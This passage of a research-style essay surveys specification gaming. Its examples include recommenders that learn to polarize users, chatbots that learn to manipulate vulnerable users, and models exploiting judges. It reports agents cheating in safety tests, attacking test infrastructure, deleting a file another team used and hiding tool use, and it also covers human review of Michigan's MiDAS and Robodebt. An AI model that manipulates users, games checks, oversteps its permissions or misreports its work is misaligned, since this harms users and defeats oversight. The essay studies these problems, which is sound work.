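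In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. Whenever left- or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

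Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time rewarding it for future clicks as well as immediate ones. For left- and right-wing users, it learned a strategy with three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked them.
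3. In the second half, it mostly showed articles from the user's own side, which the user had become more likely to click.

A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks if nothing changed. Replacing 8 of those with right-wing articles would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If that raised the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to the maximum, the final 15 articles would gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks, for a net gain of nearly 3.

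The recommender used the same strategy on users with new combinations of preferences. But it recommended centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarize. This suggests that the strategy depended on the opportunity for tampering and was not a general tendency to show people things they dislike.

But tampering earned rewards similar to those of a much cruder program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. A platform could therefore have avoided deliberate polarization without losing much engagement. Repeated training still kept leading to the manipulative strategy, so even when manipulation brings little extra engagement, a company can't assume that its recommender will avoid it.

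Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how designers could detect and discourage such changes. In their simulation, users with certain tastes made more predictable choices than others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people toward those tastes. The researchers measured the value of the recommended items in three ways: by the tastes users had developed under the recommender, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They used the last as a rough substitute for how tastes would change naturally.

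They also trained recommenders on the sum of the three scores, which penalizes items that suit only people whose tastes the recommender has changed:

| Recommender | Score by the tastes it induced | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
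| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An ordinary engagement measure uses only the first column of scores, so it would rank the unpenalized long-term recommender as the best of the four. But when judged by people's initial tastes, that recommender scored slightly below zero. The short-sighted recommender also moved people away from their initial tastes, though less strongly, so ignoring the future did not make it harmless.

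With the penalty, the long-term recommender went from worst to best when scored by users' initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the score by induced tastes fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that earns money from engagement might not accept that loss. The penalty could also discourage changes people would welcome, such as a growing interest in classical music, because neither initial tastes nor random recommendations show how someone's tastes would develop with good recommendations.

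A real company can't observe tastes directly and would have to estimate them from clicks. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalized long-term recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the estimates understated the damage. The unpenalized recommender's estimated score by initial tastes was 1.28, while its true score was −0.08.

### The objection that the effects are built in

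The main objection to these studies is that the researchers built the possibility of manipulation into their simulations. Krueger and colleagues say that their recommender changes its audience "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarize people, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would manipulate its users. None of these studies can show how often real recommenders manipulate people.

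The simulations show that training affects whether a model learns to steer, a result their designers did not simply build in. The two-number test gives every model the same opportunity to steer, but ordinary training produces models that don't use it, while selection among models produces ones that do. The comparison between short-sighted and long-term recommenders also keeps the users the same and varies only the training. These results support the claim that if a system can gain from changing people, some training methods are much more likely than others to teach it to do so.

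The assumed effects on people have some basis in research. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which people were more likely to believe a false news story after seeing it once. Kasirzadeh and Evans rely on a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing political views on social media can increase polarization. But the researchers had to invent, for their simulations, how large these effects are, how long they last and how easily a recommender can detect them among everything else that influences people.

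Evidence from deployed recommenders would have to show that the ranking had learned to change its users, not just that it influenced them. A rise in the time people spend in an app isn't enough, because better recommendations could also cause it. The audit of Twitter covered only immediate reactions, so it can't show this either. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

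A platform could test this by randomly assigning people to short-sighted and long-term versions of the same recommender. It would measure everyone's tastes before and after in the same neutral way, such as with a survey or a random selection of posts. If the long-term version made people more predictable and gained engagement as a result, that would be good evidence of steering. To show that training had favored the recommender because of this effect, the platform would also need to retrain it without rewarding it for changes in taste and see whether the behavior disappeared.

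### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A chatbot rewarded on ratings from the people it talks to has a similar opportunity, because it can improve its ratings by influencing those people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception.

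The models also learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with everyone else, even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. This makes the manipulation hard to notice. If a developer reviewed 50 conversations chosen at random, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none involved a vulnerable user. An average satisfaction score would be even less helpful, since successful manipulation increases it.

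These users were simulated too, so like the recommender studies, the experiment can't show how common the behavior is with real people. But it does suggest that the incentive depends on where the reward comes from. A language model that only imitates a fixed collection of text gets no reward for changing its readers, whereas a recommender trained on long-term engagement does. The form of a system's output affects how it can act on the incentive. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation could choose among three sources, while a chatbot can write a different message for each person.

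Users may not notice manipulation, and so may not give it bad ratings. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 people work on problems with both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. Only 7 described a difference in terms related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness. One participant blamed their own irrelevant questions for doing worse with the more sycophantic chatbot. On average, participants felt they improved more with the less sycophantic one, so users' ratings might contain some useful information even when they can't explain them. The researchers controlled how sycophantic the chatbots were, so the study doesn't show that user feedback would have produced the same behavior.

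Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence and suspects that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but doesn't know how sycophantic it is. If the chatbot agrees too readily, the user soon notices and becomes skeptical. But when the sycophancy is less obvious, the user can still become increasingly confident in a false belief, despite learning roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is. A chatbot trained on such a user's approval could therefore get more of it by flattering the user moderately than by flattering them heavily.

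## How optimization pressure changes the rate of gaming

A chatbot learns to flatter people only if flattering answers appear during training and are reinforced. How likely this is depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly and over what time horizon developers select outputs or models for high scores. A small calculation shows the effect of this selection for any kind of candidate.

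Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus a random error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Someone measures n candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

The score is the sum of value and error, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winner's score averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's value averages 1.09. With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages about 3.55 and its value about 1.77.

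Choosing from more candidates therefore helps but makes the score more misleading, as the gap between score and worth grows from 1.09 to 1.77. A noisier measure widens the gap further. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 would score 5.61 and be worth only 1.12.

Rare but very large errors can be worse, because then choosing from more candidates can do harm. Suppose the errors are as before, except that one candidate in a hundred also exploits a flaw in the measure that adds 10 points to its score. A candidate like this almost always wins if it is present, although on average it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one is present is about 10% among 10 candidates and 63% among 100:

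| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's worth, normal errors | Winner's score, with the flaw | Winner's worth, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.89 | 0.77 |

With the flaw, going from 10 candidates to 100 more than doubles the winner's score but lowers its value. The winner's value would recover with thousands of candidates, because many would exploit the flaw equally and the best of them would win. It would not recover if the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that they can be any size and large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. A score of 10 most likely consists of 5 points of value and 5 of error when both follow bell curves, but it is probably almost all error when only the error is heavy-tailed. In that case, the winner's value falls back toward 0, the average for a randomly picked candidate,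 as the number of candidates grows.

The candidates could be loan applicants, videos or a chatbot's draft replies. The form of a system's output affects how many there are. A system that can answer only "yes" or "no" has two candidates per question, and the better-scoring of the two is worth only 0.40 in the first example. But training also selects among possible models, and there are a vast number of those even if each can answer only "yes" or "no".

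### Training against a reward model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its judgments. Then they optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

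The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured pressure by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, so d is 1.18 for 10 answers and 1.90 for 100. The change in the gold score roughly followed these formulas:

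best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β how fast exploiting the reward model's errors cancels that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at a d of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would make the answers worse. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

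The experiment showed that the same reward model can be a good guide under light optimization pressure and a bad one under heavy pressure. Because the gold scores also came from a model, it didn't show how real people would have rated the answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues later reduced the problem by training several reward models and being cautious where the models disagreed, though this can't help with a mistake that all the models share.

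### Judges that write out a verdict

Those reward models had scalar heads. Some newer judges are generative and write a verdict in words, sometimes after explaining it. A judge that explains itself might be harder to fool. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using three generative judges. The first answered only "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct. The second marked every step as correct or incorrect before giving a verdict, and the third also wrote a reason for each mark.

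At first, the model learned to exploit all three judges. It attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge gave the whole response full marks. The two judges that marked individual solution steps were giving perfect scores within 50 to 100 training steps. The yes-or-no judge worked until about training step 400, then failed suddenly. The model's accuracy on real tests dropped almost to zero.

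Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding a response only if it contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. Training with the judge that gave reasons then raised the model's average accuracy on three tests from 29.7% to 41.1%, compared with 38% for a model rewarded when its answers matched the correct ones. Accuracy reached 34.0% with the judge that marked steps without explanation and 33.5% with the yes-or-no judge.

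The model found new exploits when the reward formula changed. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps marked correct. The model began to split simple arithmetic into extra steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. If one step is wrong, this raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 (94.7%) to 38/39 (97.4%) without improving the solution. When another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, the model presented the entire solution as a single step.

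The problem also occurred in another test that had no separate judge. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. This worked for about 150 training steps, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

So models can exploit both kinds of judge, but these experiments don't show which kind is more vulnerable, because Gao and colleagues used scalar judges for general instructions, while Rahman and colleagues used generative judges for mathematics. They describe the exploits as unique to training with generative judges, but Rahman and colleagues did not train a model against a scalar judge for comparison. At least the tricks with the number of steps would probably work against any judge that marked steps one by one, because they exploit the formula that combines the marks.

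In all these experiments, the misalignment is in the model that learns to game the judge. The judge only makes an error when it gives a high score for the wrong problem, as a spam filter does when a spammer gets past it by adding the word "meeting". In the reward models that Puri and Prakash trained to prefer harmful advice, by contrast, the judge itself had learned the wrong preference.

That model is generative in every case, but only because the researchers chose to optimize a generative model. A predictor can also learn to exploit a measure when it is optimized. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation only chose among three sources, but it still learned to exploit the measure it was trained on, which was clicks.

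### What reinforcement learning does to a model's behavior

A model that learned to exploit a judge during training may go on to exploit other measures when people use it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested for this in eight settings:

| Setting | What counts as gaming | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
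| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones | Conversation |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty | Commands and a file of answers |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | Entries in a sales tool |
| Coding (an easy and a hard version) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result | Code |
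| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a better email assistant | "Read" or "ignore" |
| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Picking a wrong answer because the grader will reward it | A choice |
| Multiple choice between two actions | Picking the misaligned action because it earns a high reward | A choice |

In the control version of the email task, the same kind of email recommends a replacement for the user's Slack assistant, so the model has no reason to hide it. If a model hid the original email 40% of the time and the control email 10% of the time, its gaming rate would be 30%.

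Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models to isolate the effect of training. In each pair, a developer had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% could mean going from 10% of attempts to 27%. The 32% increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. The other three increases were at least 56%.

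The rate of gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, including data entry, and by 43% in the others. One explanation is that developers often use coding problems for this kind of training, so the models may have learned similar tricks from them. Another is that the training made the models more capable. The earlier models often didn't get far enough in complicated tasks, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat.

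The second explanation works less well for the three settings that require only a label (the email task and the two multiple-choice tasks), since choosing an option takes little skill. Reinforcement learning raised the models' average rate of gaming in seven of the eight settings, so it must have done so in at least two of these three. Among the leading models, the multiple-choice task with the scoring revealed had one of the three highest average rates, along with easy coding and sales.

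A system can therefore game its specification without open-ended output, since choosing "ignore" is enough if the choice hides information from the user. But the systems that made these choices were language models, which can reason at length before answering and understood from the prompt how they would be scored. An ordinary spam filter also sorts email into two groups, but it has no information about who will rate it or what might replace it.

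The four pairs show the effect of adding reinforcement learning, but not how the rate of gaming changes as more is added. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, which varied selection more directly, frequent selection among many models made steering more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which is another way of searching for a high-scoring response. All six models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort.

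Prohibiting the specific exploit in the prompt nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but reduced it only slightly in the coding settings. Outside an experiment, developers would often not know which exploit to prohibit.

### How often current agents cheat

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test.

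Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, and most did not admit it when asked. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

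A new model can still be worse than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) later reported that this OpenAI model carried out prohibited attacks more often than two of its predecessors, in simulations with its cybersecurity filters turned off.

The security company Gray Swan found large differences between models when it tested 20 of them on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes this example and gives further results:

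| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the best models is uncertain. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ greatly, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%.

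Rates like these may also undercount cheating. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and describes its figures as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its figures show what its detection tool found, not how any model behaves in general. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Its alternative is to build known loopholes into the tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model uses one.

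Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has cheated. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which a prompt told GPT-6 Astra that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final report. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of 5 games. The model may have interpreted the original wording as allowing tools, but its failure to mention the program is still concerning.

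A model's cheating rate also depends on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

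Vaid's agents cheated more because of what they had just read, without any further training. Optimization pressure during training is therefore only one influence on the rate of gaming, and a rate measured in one test applies only to that test's conditions.

### What the differences say about output form

All the agents in Gray Swan's test are generative, yet the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Their shared output form can't explain that difference, so someone choosing an agent would learn much more from its test results than from knowing that it is generative.

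Optimization pressure may not explain the ranking either. Companies seldom disclose how much reinforcement learning each model received, so outsiders can't check whether the models that cheat most received the most. What the training rewarded probably matters too. A developer who finds a loophole during training can close it, much as Rahman and colleagues did with their rule about answers, and more training might then improve the model's behavior. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating without changing the kind of output.

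A wide spread among generative systems doesn't prove that predictive systems are just as prone to gaming. Men's heights vary by much more than the average difference between men and women, but sex still helps predict height. If researchers could give classifiers an equivalent test, they might all score below 1%.

None of these tests included a classifier, and most of the tasks would make no sense for one. A credit-scoring model, for example, can't delete a shared file or search the internet for a solution. Its cheating rate would be zero even if its training had given it the wrong objective.

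The email task could support a fairer comparison, because a classifier can also answer "read" or "ignore". Researchers could train one classifier on examples that people had labeled and another by reinforcement learning on users' satisfaction ratings. They could then give both classifiers and a language model the same emails. If only the classifier trained on ratings learned to hide messages that made users unhappy with it, the cause would be the training, since both classifiers produce the same two labels. If the language model hid such messages and neither classifier did, even after heavy training on ratings, that would be evidence that the kind of model matters in addition to the optimization pressure.

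## How much depends on acting without human review

Narayanan and Kapoor trace much of the harm from predictive AI to institutions that act on its scores. The harm may be greater when nobody checks a score first, and Chan and colleagues would count this lack of review as directness of impact. Without review, even a fixed rule that involves no planning can take money from someone's wages.

A researcher could measure how much human review matters by running the same predictor with and without it. Michigan's unemployment agency did something close to this between October 2013 and August 2015, when it let a computer system decide some fraud cases alone and involved staff in others.

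### How MiDAS found fraud

The system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and what employers said they had paid. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described what happened after MiDAS found a discrepancy, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to respond if they had chosen electronic mail and 14 if they used paper. If a claimant did not respond, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

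MiDAS then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the system intercepted tax refunds, and then the agency garnished wages.

MiDAS followed "logic trees" that the agency had written rather than learning from data, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But it worked as a classifier, since it labeled each case, and it relied on a flawed proxy, as a bail tool does when it predicts arrests. A finding of fraud required intent, which MiDAS could not determine, so it used silence and ticked boxes instead.

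People had many reasons for not answering. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013 and no longer read the agency's messages, so she missed a questionnaire the agency posted to her online account in May 2014. A year later it demanded $34,475 from her, including a $28,380 penalty. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that many people MiDAS wrongly accused had their wages garnished and lost their homes to foreclosure.

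MiDAS's findings could be reviewed, but only if the claimant asked. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court pointed out that the four remaining claimants could have appealed at several levels before the state took anything. Appeals help only people who know they have been accused, and they did not always help those people in time. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes a man who protested promptly, but the agency seized his tax refund before reviewing his evidence. The agency later concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

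### What the reversal rates can show

MiDAS's error rate is usually given as 93% for findings by computer alone and 44% for those with some human involvement. The Associated Press (2017) reported the two figures together, but they come from different reviews. According to the agency's statement to FOX 17 (2016), the 93% comes from a review it completed in November 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts as 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases. The court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* mentions the 93% only as the claimants' allegation.

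Two official documents give later figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) is a progress report, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final result.

| Review | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
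|---|---|---|
| First review, November 2016 | 93% of 22,427 reversed | Not covered |
| Progress report, May 2017 | Not covered | 47.5% of 14,454 reversed |
| Final review, August 2017 | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

The fairest comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, so the well-known 93% figure comes from an unusually bad batch.

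The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly called it fraud, and the fraud accusation brought the penalty.

The gap between 85% and 44% is weaker evidence for human review than it looks, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Suppose the agency later reversed 90% of weak cases and 20% of strong ones. If 93% of the computer-only cases and 34% of the staff cases were weak, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44% even if staff had never changed an outcome. The two groups probably did differ. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the staff cases had included contact with the claimant, so the computer-only group may have contained more people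 who never saw the questionnaire.

The figures could also understate the value of review. The agency re-examined only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the count leaves out anyone staff had cleared at the time. It therefore doesn't show whether staff prevented thousands of false accusations or almost none.

"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. Employees' names appear beside every step but one in the case of Michelle Davison, one of the five claimants. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where, she said, she no longer lived. It never sent another, even after she gave it a new address, and it still found that she had committed fraud. She won on appeal in 2017. The court noted that employees used the same logic trees as the computer, so a missing answer led to the same result whoever handled the case.

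Appeals give another measure. Michigan's auditor general found that only 8% of the computer-determined fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, though people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Comparing fraud findings from before and after August 2015 might be more informative. That month, the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency said that trained employees would decide every case from then on. But Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in the process doubted this, including a lawyer who said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. Nobody can calculate the effect of human review without knowing how much of it took place.

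### The same arithmetic in Australia

One of Michigan's errors occurred in thousands of cases that involved staff. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the next eight. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so the claimant seems to have hidden $4,000. In May 2017, the agency attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to this practice, which the U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed. Employees had not caught the error because averaging was the agency's policy.

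Australia's government made the same mistake on a much larger scale in a program known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, its welfare agency took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Before the program, agency staff had checked such discrepancies, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The agency had handled about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and by late 2016 it was sending about that many letters a week.

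In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt had no learned model that could have picked up the wrong goal. The software averaged incomes correctly, as officials had instructed. Average income was a poor proxy for what someone earned in a given fortnight, but officials chose it deliberately, even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow it. The harm came from a bad policy that took effect hundreds of thousands of times before anyone with authority stopped it. A survey that counted all harm from automated systems as misalignment would misclassify Robodebt.

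### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Governments often respond to such scandals by requiring a person to take part in each decision. Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this general kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors and can be blamed for any that get through. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say on the plan.

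One reason for his pessimism is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still misclassified more than half of the images when it was wrong, getting only 45% correct.

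Reviewers can also rely on a tool too little. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations about which employment program would suit each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the advice. Reviewers like these would protect people from a bad predictor, but they would also keep people from benefiting from a good one.

Workplace rules can encourage human reviewers to agree with a computer. Michigan's consultants had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommendation from MiDAS. Under their proposal, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, but not to agree with it. They also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. An examiner with a long list of cases would have had good reason to agree with the computer.

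Reviewing an AI agent is harder still, because it may take many actions and produce more than anyone can read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found the agents' code difficult to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A reviewer who checks only the test results will miss specification gaming when an agent writes code just to pass the tests.

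The interviews don't show how many errors got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They do show that people can oversee an agent's work before it is finished as well as afterwards. The developers set limits on what an agent could do before they started it, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. A limit on an agent's permissions still works if the person who set it stops paying attention.

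Human review seems to help most when the reviewer learns something that wasn't in the system's data. In 15% of the reversals that Michigan reported in May 2017, the agency had reached the claimant and obtained new information. Such information is like the broken leg in Meehl's example of the professor. An employee who applies the computer's rule to only the computer's record is unlikely to reach a different answer.

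### What European law counts as a decision

European law restricts some decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorizes it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

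The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve every result without reading it. European data protection authorities addressed this in 2018 guidance, which says that token review does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A second loophole opens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation, but refused to disclose which data it had used and how it had weighted them. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

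The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender could not give her one.

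Under this ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how much it influences the lender in practice, not on the form of the output or whether a person appears somewhere in the process. The same score can therefore be a decision at one lender and only information at another. Davison's file named many employees, but a court applying the SCHUFA test would ask whether any of them could have reached a different result. The ruling doesn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies, so lenders who give it moderate weight can't be sure whether the article covers them.

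Article 22 sets no standard for the quality of the score, so it would treat an accurate credit model and a misaligned one alike. The remedy it offers most often is human intervention, which Green considers unreliable.

### Whether autonomy makes misalignment more likely

For a predictor that stays the same, autonomy mostly increases the damage and leaves the rate of misalignment alone. A simple formula separates the two:

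expected harm = n × m × (1 − c) × h

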